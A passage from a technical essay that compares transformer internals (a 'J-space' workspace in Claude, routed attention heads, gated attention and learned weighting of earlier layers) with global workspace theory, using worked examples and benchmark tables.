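Head 3 made the largest single write, but its content, B, lost because heads 1 and 2 together wrote more of A. On another text, head 3 might write A too. The competition is between A and B, and the heads are closer to Baars's specialists, which can work together to support one signal. Nothing stopped any of the heads from writing, and B was in the stream before it lost.

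A transformer could instead be compared with the theory by treating the J-space, rather than the whole residual stream, as the workspace. Every write enters the stream, so contents would not compete for entry if the whole stream were the workspace. Contents in the stream can compete for entry to the J-space, because a write can be in the stream without its content becoming established in the J-space. On this comparison, Chandaria and colleagues' doubts about attention need not apply to the J-space.

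Attention could also affect which content wins. A later head computes its query from a stream in which A is already stronger, so it may attend to positions that supply more of A. Heads like the copy suppressor in GPT-2 could subtract from B. All three mechanisms might operate together.

In the workspace layers, the next feed-forward block responds up to about ten times as strongly to a J-lens vector as to a random direction. But the researchers tested one vector at a time, and a block that amplified all J-space contents equally would give the same result. They could locate the competition by repeating the country experiment with either the attention weights or the feed-forward outputs held fixed between layers 21 and 42, and seeing which change stops the blend from resolving.

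### A set, a stream or a workspace

Anthropic invited three commentaries and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The commentators agree that the J-space is an important finding, but they differ, or are unsure, about how fully it qualifies as a workspace.

Dehaene and Naccache objected in their first draft that nobody had shown competitive, all-or-none entry. They proposed showing a model an image at different contrasts. If ignition occurs, the J-space should switch on suddenly at some threshold contrast, while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. At that threshold, repeated runs should split into two groups. They also suggested asking the model to hold two concepts at once, to look for interference.

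The country blends and the double task came after that draft. Dehaene and Naccache accept them as signs of limited capacity but say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble human ones. The contrast test would vary the strength of one content by itself, whereas the blends varied only the proportions of two contents.

Another of their suggestions concerns holding a content over time. People seem to need to be aware of a signal to link it to an event a second or two later, but not to link it to an event that overlaps with it. The equivalent for Claude is a list whose first word determines its last. For example, a list that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired Claude's completions when other words separated the first and last words, but not when the two were adjacent.

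Dehaene and Naccache, who put human working memory at three or four items, think the figure of 25 active vectors seems high. They suspect that many of the vectors describe aspects of one thing, and that the J-space may hold a single state of mind. The second commentary, by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, gives a reason to think the figure could be too low. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept such as "sheepdog" that may take several. Both errors could occur at once, so the number is a poor guide to how limited the J-space's capacity is.

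Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **Privileged set:** some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- **Privileged stream:** these representations also form a unified whole, for example because shared mechanisms control what enters and what effects it has.
- **GWT workspace:** the stream also has the features that the theory describes, including modules and broadcast to all of them.

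They find strong evidence for a privileged set and suggestive evidence for a stream. Competition matters mostly to the claim about a stream. If the contents only formed a set, those useful for arithmetic and those useful for stories could become available by separate routes, without affecting each other. In a stream, what is already there should affect what can enter.

The results of the double task are mixed by this standard. Two concepts share tokens as often as they would by chance, which is what one would expect from a mere set. But a computed answer almost never shares a token with a concept, which is easier to explain if the two use a common mechanism.

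The four also warn that the method could produce some of the apparent unity. The lens finds directions by their effect on the model's later output, so it will tend to find influential directions even if they exert that influence in different ways. The broadcast heads' scores are averages over many vectors, so a head could score highly by relaying only part of the J-space. The four would be more convinced by heads that carried most of it faithfully.

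The third commentator, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, takes no strong position on the comparison with global workspace theory. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but he is less sure about the details of its structure, and most of the evidence for competition concerns those details.

His own explanation of this memory requires little competition. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts before it is clear which will be useful, and later layers retrieve the ones they need. Useful concepts get consistent directions because many circuits write and read them. On this account, many facts can enter the memory together, and selection happens at retrieval.

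Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported, instructions gave moderate control, and the bands of layers were less distinct than Claude's. Tests with several languages and with typing errors succeeded, but tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker. In questions with a middle step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle concept.

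His list of replicated experiments doesn't include the word lists, the blended countries or the double task. So evidence from a second model supports the existence of something like the J-space, but the evidence for competition within it comes mainly from Claude.

### Choosing among objects in a picture

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Jiahao Huang and Jun Wang, November 2026) extends the evidence on selection to models that take both images and text. Huang and Wang adapted the J-lens to these models and used it on 100 photographs, each with three chosen objects. For each object, they wrote a question that identified it by its colour, position or surroundings without naming it, then read the model's state just before it answered.

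A layer passed the test for a photograph if the requested object's name ranked above the other two names under all three questions. A model that always favoured the most prominent object would fail, since it would put the same name first each time. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the pass rate was near zero in the early layers and rose sharply in the range the researchers identified as the workspace. The rate rose much less when a plain grey image replaced the photograph, so the questions were selecting information from the picture.

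The pattern held across nine models from three families, although the layers were organised differently in each. Larger Qwen and Gemma models selected more reliably than smaller ones.

Here the choice clearly depends on what the system is trying to do (the fifth question), because the picture stays the same and only the question about it changes. There is weaker evidence on whether the names that aren't requested lose strength, because the pass rate compares three ranks. The requested name could rise above the others while they stayed as strong as before.

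One picture in the study contained a cup and a book. The model answered "cup" both when asked directly about the cup and when told to ignore the book and name the other object. The change in wording was enough to make "book" less readable under the instruction to ignore it.

The other picture showed a dog in front and a cat beside a tree in the distance. A question about the distant animal made both "cat" and "tree" more readable, and "tree" became readable at an earlier layer than "cat", even though "cat" was the answer. The question seems to have selected a part of the scene that contained more than one object.

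Huang and Wang also followed selection during training, in a model whose image and language networks stayed fixed while a small connector between them was trained. The names of objects in a picture became readable early, but the model did not reliably favour the one the question called for until later.

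## Mixture-of-head attention: a router chooses the heads

In Claude, contents seem to compete after the attention heads have written them to the residual stream. Engineers have also built transformers in which the heads compete to write to it. For each token, a small learned function called a router scores the heads in a layer, and only the highest-scoring heads contribute. This is meant to save computation, since many heads add little on any given token. The ranking also creates competition between heads that an ordinary transformer lacks, because a head that rises in the ranking can displace another.

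The idea comes from mixture-of-experts models, which usually route tokens among feed-forward blocks. According to *A Mixture of h-1 Heads is Better than h Heads* (2020), ordinary multi-head attention is already a mixture of experts with equal weights. For example, if three heads write A, B and C, and each pair of heads is one expert, the experts produce A + B, A + C and B + C. Their average is two thirds of A + B + C, so multiplying it by 1.5 gives the ordinary sum. A router replaces the equal weights with weights that depend on the token.

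### From scores to weights

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture of Attention Heads*, gave each attention layer a router. For every token, the layer goes through five steps:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix, which gives one score per head.
2. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one.
3. The router keeps the *k* largest weights and sets the others to zero.
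4. It divides the remaining weights by their total, so that they add up to one again.
5. The layer multiplies each selected head's output by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose the router scores four heads 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If *k* is 2, the last two heads write nothing, and the weights of the first two are rescaled to 0.73 and 0.27.

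*MoH* (Mixture-of-Head attention; Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) added "shared" heads, which run on every token and are meant to hold knowledge that is useful everywhere, such as rules of grammar. The router ranks only the other, "routed" heads. A separate softmax divides a total weight of one between the two groups. If the shared heads get 0.7 and the routed heads 0.3, and the four heads above are the routed ones, the two selected heads get weights of 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.19 and 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.07.

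Jin and colleagues' formula discards the weight that softmax gave to the unselected heads. It does not rescale the weights of the two selected heads to add up to the routed heads' full share.

Without rescaling, as in MoH, a head that is not selected writes nothing but can still make the selected heads' writes smaller. If the third head's score rises from 0 to 0.9, it stays in third place. With rescaling, the two selected heads keep their weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Without it, and leaving aside the split between groups, their weights fall from 0.64 and 0.24 to 0.57 and 0.21. If the third head's score reaches 1.1, it overtakes the second head, whose weight drops to zero with or without rescaling.

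Jin and colleagues used a third rule to convert Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already trained. They ranked the heads by the length of their query vectors instead of using a learned router. Weighting the heads' outputs would have disturbed the trained layers too much, so each selected head kept a weight of 1, and the heads competed only to be selected.

### What selection costs

The table compares the two designs with ordinary attention. Higher scores are better. The translation scores measure overlap with human translations, and their ranges cover two models with ordinary attention and the same design, trained by different groups.

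| Source and model | Heads active per token | Test | Ordinary attention | Routed heads |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Zhang and colleagues, large model | 50% | English–German translation | 28.4–29.3 | 29.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, large model | 50% | English–French translation | 41.8–43.2 | 43.7 |
| Jin and colleagues, 186 million parameters | 50% | Six language benchmarks | 43.9 | 45.4 |
| Jin and colleagues, 882 million parameters | 75% | Six language benchmarks | 47.9 | 48.5 |
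| Jin and colleagues, 882 million parameters | 50% | Six language benchmarks | 47.9 | 47.5 |
| Jin and colleagues, image classifier | 50% | ImageNet accuracy | 84.8 | 84.7 |
| Jin and colleagues, converted Llama 3 8B | 75% | Fourteen benchmarks | 64.7 | 64.8 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise that the converted Llama beat the original by 2.4 points, but the converted model had also trained on 400 billion more tokens. The last row of the table instead compares it with a version that had ordinary attention and 300 billion of those extra tokens, on a slightly different set of benchmarks. In this comparison, the gain almost disappears, and the score on school maths problems falls from 58.6 to 56.9. Still, the model lost little overall with a quarter of its heads inactive. In image generation, MoH did better than ordinary attention with 90 per cent of the heads active and worse with 75 per cent.

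SwitchHead, a design from 2024, applies routing inside the heads. It has only a few heads, all of which run. Each head computes one set of attention weights, but a router chooses which of several value and output matrices the head uses. The competition is therefore between different ways of carrying and writing information from the same positions. According to the survey *Speed Always Wins* (2025), SwitchHead reduces the computation in attention by a factor of up to eight without loss of performance. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, it scored more than 3.5 points higher than an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation.

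In most of these experiments, letting more heads write improved the results. When Zhang and colleagues kept 32 heads and raised *k* from 4 to 8 to 16, the English–German score rose from 27.5 to 28.8 to 29.4. In the image classifier built by Jin and colleagues, adding shared heads, which are exempt from the competition, raised accuracy from 75.6 to 78.3 per cent. The smallest language model was an exception and did better with 50 per cent of its heads than with 75 per cent. Jin and colleagues suggest that using fewer heads kept a small model from overfitting a small dataset. In these experiments the limit on heads mainly saves computation, whereas Butlin and colleagues expected a limited workspace to force a system to learn compact representations.

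Competition seems to make the heads more specialised. A routed head learns only from the tokens for which the router selects it. The average similarity between two heads' attention patterns, where 1 means identical, was 0.43 in a language model with MoH and 0.48 in one with ordinary attention. The heads' outputs were also less alike with MoH. This is a modest step towards the separate specialists that global workspace theory requires.

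### Heads as rivals

With a router, the heads in a layer do compete, and a higher score for one head can reduce another's weight or prevent its selection. Exclusion is also stricter than in softmax attention, because an unselected head has a weight of exactly zero.

That exclusion applies to only one position. A head that loses at the tenth token may win at the eleventh. In MoH, it can then read the tenth token too, because every head keeps a key and a value for every token, including those where it wrote nothing.

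*Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026), which builds on MoH, removes this second chance. A head that isn't selected at a token stores no key or value for it, so that head cannot read the token later. In one example, a layer selects two of its four heads for each token. Token 8 uses heads 0 and 3, and token 9 uses heads 2 and 3, so token 9 can read token 8 only through head 3. If a router picked 8 of 32 heads at random for each token, any two tokens would share two heads on average.

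Even under this stricter rule, excluding a head does not necessarily exclude its content. If the router switches off a head that would have written "John", another head may write it instead, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small do. The number of active heads is also a poor measure of the number of contents. A router does limit how many items can enter, the kind of rule that Tait and colleagues found missing from ordinary transformers, but it limits heads rather than contents.

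The router reads the token's vector after earlier layers have changed it, so its choice of heads can depend on what the stream already holds. In the sentence about a bank and a river, the router could choose different heads if the stream holds the "riverside" meaning of "bank" than if it holds the "lender" meaning.

It is less clear how much trained routers use such context. In the first layer of a translation model, Zhang and colleagues found one head associated with names such as "Socrates" and another with places such as "Freiburg", but in that layer the vector contains little besides the token itself. They found no clear patterns in other layers. Jin and colleagues found that the last layer used different heads for different tasks. This difference could reflect the topic or merely the vocabulary.

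Evidence from routed feed-forward blocks suggests that routers use simpler cues. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports no obvious link between a text's topic and the blocks its router chose. The router always sent indentation in code to the same blocks, especially in the first and last layers, and often sent neighbouring tokens to the same block. A more direct test for routed heads would be to put the same word in different contexts and check whether the selected heads change.

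A router can also use more than the current token's vector. *Attention-Aware Routing* (2026) adds a summary of recent attention weights to the input of a router for feed-forward blocks, and trains only the router. The router's choice can then also depend on where the model has recently been attending.

### Keeping a few heads from winning everything

Routers tend to settle on a few favourites. Winning heads learn from the tokens they process, which makes them better candidates next time, while losing heads stay as they are. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty during training:

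penalty = N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

N is the number of heads. For each head, f is its share of all selections, and P is its share of the softmax weights before selection. Suppose four heads have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on both measures. The penalty is 4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08. If all the shares were 0.25, the penalty would be 1.

Training cannot adjust f smoothly because selections change in jumps. It can adjust P, and the pressure on each head's P is proportional to that head's f. In this example, the penalty pushes the favourite's weight down seven times as hard as any other head's. The softmax weights must add up to one, so the other heads gain what the favourite loses. Jin and colleagues use nearly the same penalty for the routed heads and exclude the shared heads. Both research teams multiply the penalty by only 0.01 so that it doesn't outweigh the main goal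 of predicting well.

It seems to work. In one layer of the translation model with 32 heads, every head received between 1 and 5 per cent of the selections. An equal share would be 3.1 per cent.

Workspace models also have ways to end a content's dominance, such as the fading of the refrigerator's hum in Baars's account and the effect of errors in the Stroop simulation, but these operate while the system is running. The load-balancing penalty applies only during training, so it would not stop a trained router from selecting the same head for a hundred similar tokens in a row.

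Equal use is also an odd goal for a workspace. A specialist that detects the smell of smoke should win rarely, but outright when it does. If the penalty succeeded completely, it would win as often as any other specialist.

### A fixed number of winners

Most workspace models admit one content or coalition at a time, whereas a router with a fixed *k* always selects *k* heads, regardless of the gaps between their scores. If *k* is 2 and the scores are 5, 1, 0 and −1, the router selects the second head even though its score is far below the first and its rescaled weight is only 0.02. If the scores are 1.02, 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99, the router excludes the third head even though its score is only 0.01 below the second.

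Unlike the members of one of Baars's coalitions, the selected heads can have conflicting effects, because the router scores each head separately, without using their outputs. One head could raise the score of "love" as the next word while another lowers it.

*SHRP* (2025), a method for compressing transformers that analyse text, selects a single head per layer for each input. In its pruning experiments, selecting more than one head lowered accuracy significantly, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found in translation. Selecting a single head looks more like the Conscious Turing Machine, which admits one chunk at a time. But the selection happens separately in each layer, so a twelve-layer network would have twelve winners, and their writes would all accumulate in the same stream.

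*Grouped Query Experts* (2026) divides the heads into fixed groups, and the router selects the top *k* within each group. Every group therefore contributes to every token, and a strong head in one group can't displace a weak one in another. The separate quota for perceptions in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's agent works similarly.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed *k* is too inflexible, so in *PVChat*, a system that answers questions about particular people in videos, they let the number of active heads vary. Their router sets negative scores to zero and switches on every routed head with a positive score, so raising one head's score has no effect on the others. To keep the number of active heads near a target, they use separate training penalties for too many and too few.

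### A worker or a finished message

A router usually chooses heads before they have attended to anything, which a lay summary of *MoH* compares to "picking the best team members for a job". This suggests an objection to treating routed heads as an implementation of global workspace theory, in which the workspace selects among messages that are already finished.

Published descriptions of MoH disagree about whether it drops the unselected heads before or after they do their work. Jin and colleagues left out the unselected heads' work when they measured speed, and with half the heads active the attention step took 0.86 milliseconds instead of 1.38. Piękos, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025) write in *Mixture of Sparse Attention* that MoH requires the attention weights of all the heads. If so, the unselected heads do much of their work, and the layer then discards the results. The objection holds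 either way, because the router chooses heads using the token's vector and never uses their results.

Whether global workspace theory requires selection after processing depends on which part of the theory one considers. Some of its best evidence, from ignored words and from missed targets in the attentional blink, concerns results that the brain produced but that did not enter the workspace. A head that the router leaves out produces no such result, because it never runs.

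But global workspace theory also involves choosing which modules to use. In Butlin and colleagues' dinner-party example for GWT-4, a person calls on each faculty before it has produced anything. A router that reads the stream and switches on heads does something similar, so it could supply part of what GWT-4 requires. It doesn't control entry to the workspace in the way the competition should, though, because the layer adds the outputs of all the selected heads, whatever they contain.

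A defender of routers could reply that choosing heads before they compute their results doesn't matter if the router predicts well enough. *MoDDiT* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes the routing gate as a "heuristic proxy for expert utility", a stand-in for how useful an expert would be. If the router always selected the heads whose results would have won, the same contents would enter the stream with less wasted computation.

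That is true of a perfect forecast, but a router can miss information that only the head would have found. Suppose one head detects negations, and the input is "Do not, under any circumstances, press the button". At "press", the router's only input is the vector for that position. If no earlier layer has carried information about "not" there, the router has no basis for choosing the negation head, even though that head is needed. An important enough signal can break into Baars's workspace, but a head that hasn't run can't produce one.

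Such mistakes are hard to correct in training. When the layer multiplies a selected head's output by its weight, training can measure whether a larger weight would have improved the prediction. An unselected head contributes no output, so training can't measure whether it would have helped, and a useful head can remain unselected. Load balancing helps by making the router select heads it would otherwise leave out.

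*Autonomy-of-Experts Models* (2025) identifies the same weakness in routers for feed-forward blocks and removes the router. Every block starts processing the token, the layer ranks the blocks by the size of their internal activations, and only the top-ranked ones finish. The choice therefore depends on computation the blocks have already begun, although a large activation isn't always a useful one. Ranking by activation also resembles Baars's account, in which a signal's strength is its level of activation. The converted Llama is slightly closer to this approach because the length of a head's query depends on the head's own weights, but the head has not yet used the query to read anything.

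Researchers could measure how much is lost by relying on the router's forecast of which heads will be useful. They could run every head at a position, remove each output in turn, and rank the heads by how much each removal worsens the model's prediction. If that ranking usually agreed with the router's, the objection would have little practical force. The theory's claim about unconscious processing would still distinguish routing from competition between computed outputs, because the heads that lose under routing produce nothing.

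### When heads choose the tokens

A router can also choose tokens for each head. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes token choice, in which each token gets its top-scoring experts, from expert choice, in which each expert gets its top-scoring tokens. Mixture of Sparse Attention (MoSA) applies expert choice to attention heads.

Each MoSA head has its own router, which gives every token a score between 0 and 1. The head keeps the *k* highest-scoring tokens and computes attention only among them. It then multiplies its output at each of those positions by the token's score and writes nothing at the other positions. If *k* is 2 and four tokens score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, the head keeps the first two. If the third token's score then rises to 0.8, it replaces the second token, whose score hasn't changed.

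In MoSA, positions again compete with each other, as in ordinary attention, but each head now completely excludes the positions it doesn't select. The heads don't compete with each other, and the layer adds all their outputs. All the heads might select a given token, or none might. Because each head always processes exactly *k* tokens, no head goes unused and MoSA needs no load-balancing penalty.

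Piękos and colleagues used the computation they saved to add more heads, and kept four ordinary heads in each layer of their main models. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With the same amount of computation, it fell from 22.46 to 16.39 at the smallest of four scales and from 12.20 to 10.58 at the largest. Results improved as each head took fewer tokens, until each took about 16 or 32 of the 1,024 in a text, and got worse below that.

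These gains didn't always carry over to other tasks. At the largest scale, the ordinary model did better on five of six benchmarks. Piękos and colleagues think this is partly because many benchmark texts are very short, so the heads must process tokens they would skip in a longer text.

MoSA also selects from the whole text at once, so a token near the end can keep an earlier one from ever entering a head. In a workspace, by contrast, new content can displace content that has already had some influence. MoSA would need changes before it could generate text one token at a time, because the later tokens wouldn't exist yet when it made its selection.

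## Gated heads and learned weighting of earlier layers

A head that a router leaves out usually computes no result. With gating, every head runs, and the layer multiplies each head's result by a learned factor before adding it to the residual stream. Even a result that the gate shrinks to almost nothing has been computed, just as the ignored words in Baars's evidence were still processed. If gates made the heads compete, they would therefore be closer to global workspace theory than routers are.

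### A gate for each head

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared about thirty variants of attention, most of them with gates. Their basic formula is

gated result = result × sigmoid(X × W)

X is the normalised copy of the stream that the heads also read. A learned matrix, W, turns X into scores, and the sigmoid maps each score to a value between 0 and 1. A "headwise" gate has one score for the whole head, and an "elementwise" gate has a separate score for each number in the head's output.

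The four scores from the router example show how this differs from softmax:

| Head's score | Sigmoid gate | Softmax weight | Sigmoid gate if the third score rises to 2 | Softmax weight if the third score rises to 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

With sigmoid gates, the third head's gate can rise without lowering the others, because each gate depends only on its own head's score. The gates can also all open or all close. Adding 3 to every score raises them to 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.88 but leaves the softmax weights unchanged.

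Training could still teach two gates to move in opposite directions, because they read the same stream. For example, one might open and the other close when the text contains a number. But the second gate would be responding to the number, not to the first gate, so forcing the first gate open would not change the second.

According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model with headwise gates, multiplying a head's result by a sigmoid gate has the same effect as adding an attention sink to that head's softmax. If the gate's score is *z*, the sink's share of the softmax total is e^(−z) times that of all the real positions together. At a score of 0, the two shares are equal, so the real positions keep half the weight. At a score of −1, the sink's share is 2.72 times as large, and the real positions keep 0.27 of the weight. A gated head's positions therefore compete for weight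 with a sink that writes nothing, and other heads' scores don't enter the calculation.

### How far the gates close

Qiu and colleagues tested gates at five places in a model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, and trained every version on 400 billion tokens. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) and scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and school maths (GSM8K).

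| Where the gate acts | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No gate | 6.026 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| Queries | 5.981 | 58.7 | 54.0 |
| Keys | 6.016 | 59.2 | 50.5 |
| Values | 5.820 | 59.2 | 54.0 |
| Each head's result, elementwise | 5.761 | 60.8 | 55.3 |
| Each head's result, headwise | 5.792 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| After the output matrix | 6.017 | 59.4 | 50.9 |

The headwise gates added 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity more than raising the number of heads from 32 to 48, which added 201 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.953.

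Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to placing a gate between the value matrix and the output matrix. Without a gate, the two matrices amount to a single linear step, and adding one lets the head compute something more complicated. A gate after the output matrix can't do this, and it can't treat the heads differently because the layer has already added their writes together.

The rest of the gain seems to come from gates that are nearly closed. The average gate value was 0.116 for elementwise gates and 0.172 for headwise ones. With 32 heads, an average of 0.172 lets through about five and a half heads' worth of output. This total can vary from token to token, whereas a router that selects five or six heads would use the same number at every token. When the researchers stopped elementwise gates from falling below 0.5, perplexity rose to 5.900, which eliminated about half the improvement.

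Gates also removed most of the attention sinks. Without gates, heads gave an average of 46.7 per cent of their attention to the first token. Elementwise gates cut this to 4.8 per cent and headwise gates to 7.3 per cent, presumably because a head that can close its gate can write almost nothing without using a sink. Gates on the values reduced it only to 29.7 per cent. A value gate depends only on the position that supplies the value, so it can't respond to the current token.

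*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes two benefits of gating a head. The gate lets the head abstain when nothing in the text is relevant, and it can also filter interference out of what the head reads. In models with 10 million parameters, nearly all the gain came from abstention, but in models with 350 million, filtering contributed as much as abstention. Neither benefit involves competition between heads, since a head that abstains, like one that uses a sink, hasn't lost to another head.

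SwitchHead routes inside each head by choosing among matrices. Qiu and colleagues reduced the choice to a single option, so that the sigmoid scores could only scale the head's values, and much of the improvement remained. Some of the apparent benefit of routing, in SwitchHead and in other routers, may therefore come from gating.

### Gates in released models

Gated attention has spread quickly. In 2025, Alibaba used it in 12 of the 48 layers of Qwen3-Next, with a form of linear attention in the rest. It kept this pattern in Qwen3.5, whose 397-billion-parameter version has gates in 15 of 60 layers. Raschka, in *gated attention*, contrasts these models with Arcee AI's Trinity Large, which has an elementwise gate in each of its 60 attention layers. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, say they adopted gates largely because these seem to make training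 more stable.

Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 has gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3.1 Pro keeps gates in those layers but lets each query attend to at most 2,048 positions, which a learned indexer selects. The limit makes competition between positions stricter but leaves the heads as independent as before. Meta's Muse Spark Open, listed as an October addition in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026), also has gated attention.

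*K2-Horizon* (2026) uses a softplus gate instead of a sigmoid in its largest gated model. The paper criticises the sigmoid because the gate starts training near 0.5, which halves every head's output, and can never make an output larger than it would be without a gate. Softplus is always positive but has no upper limit. The heads still have independent gates, but a softplus gate could enlarge one head's write enough to dilute the others after normalisation, whereas a sigmoid gate can only shrink a head's write.

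### A softmax across the heads

Replacing the sigmoids with a softmax across heads would make the heads compete, because their weights would sum to a fixed total. But the gates could then no longer all close at once, and that option is what makes them useful. Even if no head had useful output, the layer would have to distribute its full weight among them, and one head might have to learn to write nothing so that it could absorb the weight.

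At least two groups have tried such a softmax. *Softmax Linear Attention* multiplies each head's share for reading, set by the query, by its share for writing, set by the key. Suppose there are two heads and a query gives them shares of 0.9 and 0.1. If an earlier token's key gives them the same shares, the strength of the connection between query and key is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the key's shares are reversed, the strength falls to 0.18. *Softmax Linear Attention* proves that, as the scores grow, the strength approaches 1 when the query and key have their largest shares on the same head and 0 when they don't.

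Adding this competition improved three kinds of linear-attention model, most clearly on tests of finding information in a long text. This supports the design, but it is weaker evidence that the competition itself helps, because Qiu and colleagues improved their models with gates that don't compete.

The other case is mostly mathematical. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, study a single attention layer that has to find one informative token among tokens of pure noise. Its signal can take several forms, and different heads learn to detect different forms. An ordinary layer averages the heads' outputs equally, so heads that detect nothing add noise. The researchers replace the separate softmaxes with a joint softmax over all heads' scores for all positions.

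Suppose two heads score the same two positions. The first gives them 3 and 0, and the second, which has detected nothing, gives both 0.

| | Share from head 1 | Share from head 2 | Total weight on position 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate softmaxes, then averaged | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| One joint softmax | 91% | 9% | 91% |

Under the joint softmax, the first head's strong match lowers the second head's share, and the total weight on the right position rises. Sagitova and colleagues prove that this arrangement can reach the lowest possible error in their setting, and that ordinary softmax generally can't.

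This design has the clearest competition between heads so far. A head wins when its own query closely matches something in the text, whereas a router has to predict which heads will be useful. The design is also closer to Baars's account, since a stronger signal gets more of the workspace. But the task suits competition because it has exactly one right token. Llama's sum, 36 + 62, instead needs contributions from three units at once. Whether a large language model would gain from the joint softmax depends on how often its heads provide competing answers rather than parts of one answer.

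### Choosing among earlier outputs

Gates and routers change what a layer adds to the stream, but later layers still read the sum of everything added so far. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced that sum. Their design counts the attention step and the feed-forward block of each layer separately, as two sublayers. The model keeps the output of every sublayer, and each new one reads a weighted average of them:

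input = α₀ × embedding + α₁ × output₁ + α₂ × output₂ + …

In a standard transformer every α is 1. Here they add up to one, and the model computes them for each token as follows:

1. It normalises a copy of each earlier output.
2. It multiplies each copy by a "pseudo-query", a vector that the reading sublayer has learned and that is the same for every token. This gives one score per output.
3. A softmax turns the scores into the weights.

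All pseudo-queries start at zero, so an untrained model weights the earlier outputs equally. Suppose that after training, one sublayer gives three earlier outputs the scores 2, 1 and 0. It reads them with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third output matches the pseudo-query better, raising its score to 2, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42.

Finished outputs compete here, but each sublayer selects separately from the same store, using its own pseudo-query. The next sublayer might score the same three outputs 0, 1 and 2, which would give the third most of the weight. No output has to win in every sublayer, whereas in a workspace all the specialists receive the same winner. An output that loses in one sublayer also stays in the store at full size, and any later sublayer can still give it most of the weight. This resembles selection at retrieval in Nanda's account of working memory.

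The competing candidates are also larger than individual heads. The model still adds up the heads' writes in a layer, and their sum is one candidate, so a later sublayer has to give a head that wrote useful information the same weight as one that added noise. The Kimi Team tried weighting earlier outputs separately for each of 16 slices of the stream, but this made prediction slightly worse. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) proposes a similar division into several independent softmaxes. In both designs, the slices are parts of the vector, not the writes of particular heads, and weighting them separately makes it less likely that one candidate will win across all of them.

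Normalising the copies in the first step stops an output from winning just because it is large. For Baars, by contrast, a signal's strength comes from its level of activation. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model with this design, describes a learned scale in the normalisation that can restore some differences in size. The model's developers kept the scale because it improved performance.

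### What the competition adds

Storing every output takes a lot of memory in a large model, so the Kimi Team also built a version that needs less. It groups the sublayers into blocks, adds the outputs within each block in the ordinary way, and applies the softmax only to the token embedding, the totals of earlier blocks and the running total of the current block. Their largest experiment used a model with 48 billion parameters and 54 sublayers, grouped into nine blocks. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, alongside an otherwise identical model with the ordinary sum.

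The new model matched the ordinary one on MMLU-Pro, a general test, and beat it on the other fourteen benchmarks. Its score rose from 36.9 to 44.4 on graduate-level science questions and from 53.5 to 57.1 on mathematics problems, but only from 73.5 to 74.6 on MMLU. Among smaller models, those using the ordinary sum needed about 1.25 times as much computation to predict text as well as those using the new design. Kimi K3 uses both this design and gated attention.

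Part of the benefit comes from removing the dilution that a growing stream causes. In the ordinary model, the layers' outputs kept growing with depth, whereas in the model with blocks they grew within each block and dropped when the next one began.

The competition itself seems to matter less. The Kimi Team replaced the softmax over depth with separate sigmoids in a smaller model, so that raising one output's weight no longer lowered the others'. The table gives the prediction loss (lower is better).

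| How a sublayer combines earlier outputs | Loss |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary sum | 1.766 |
| Learned weights, the same for every input | 1.749 |
| Sigmoid weights | 1.741 |
| Softmax weights | 1.737 |
| Softmax weights, with a query that depends on the input | 1.731 |

The team attributes the advantage of softmax over sigmoid to "competitive normalization", which forces a sharper choice, but that advantage is 0.004 out of a total improvement of 0.029. Most of the gain came from weighting the outputs at all, and making the weights depend on the input added more than making them compete.

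The trained weights also show limited selectivity. On average, each sublayer gave the most weight to the output just before its own, with some weight on the original embedding and a few strong links to distant sublayers. The Kimi Team found that some outputs received a high weight whatever the input, much like attention sinks, so an output can outcompete others without being relevant.

### Several streams side by side

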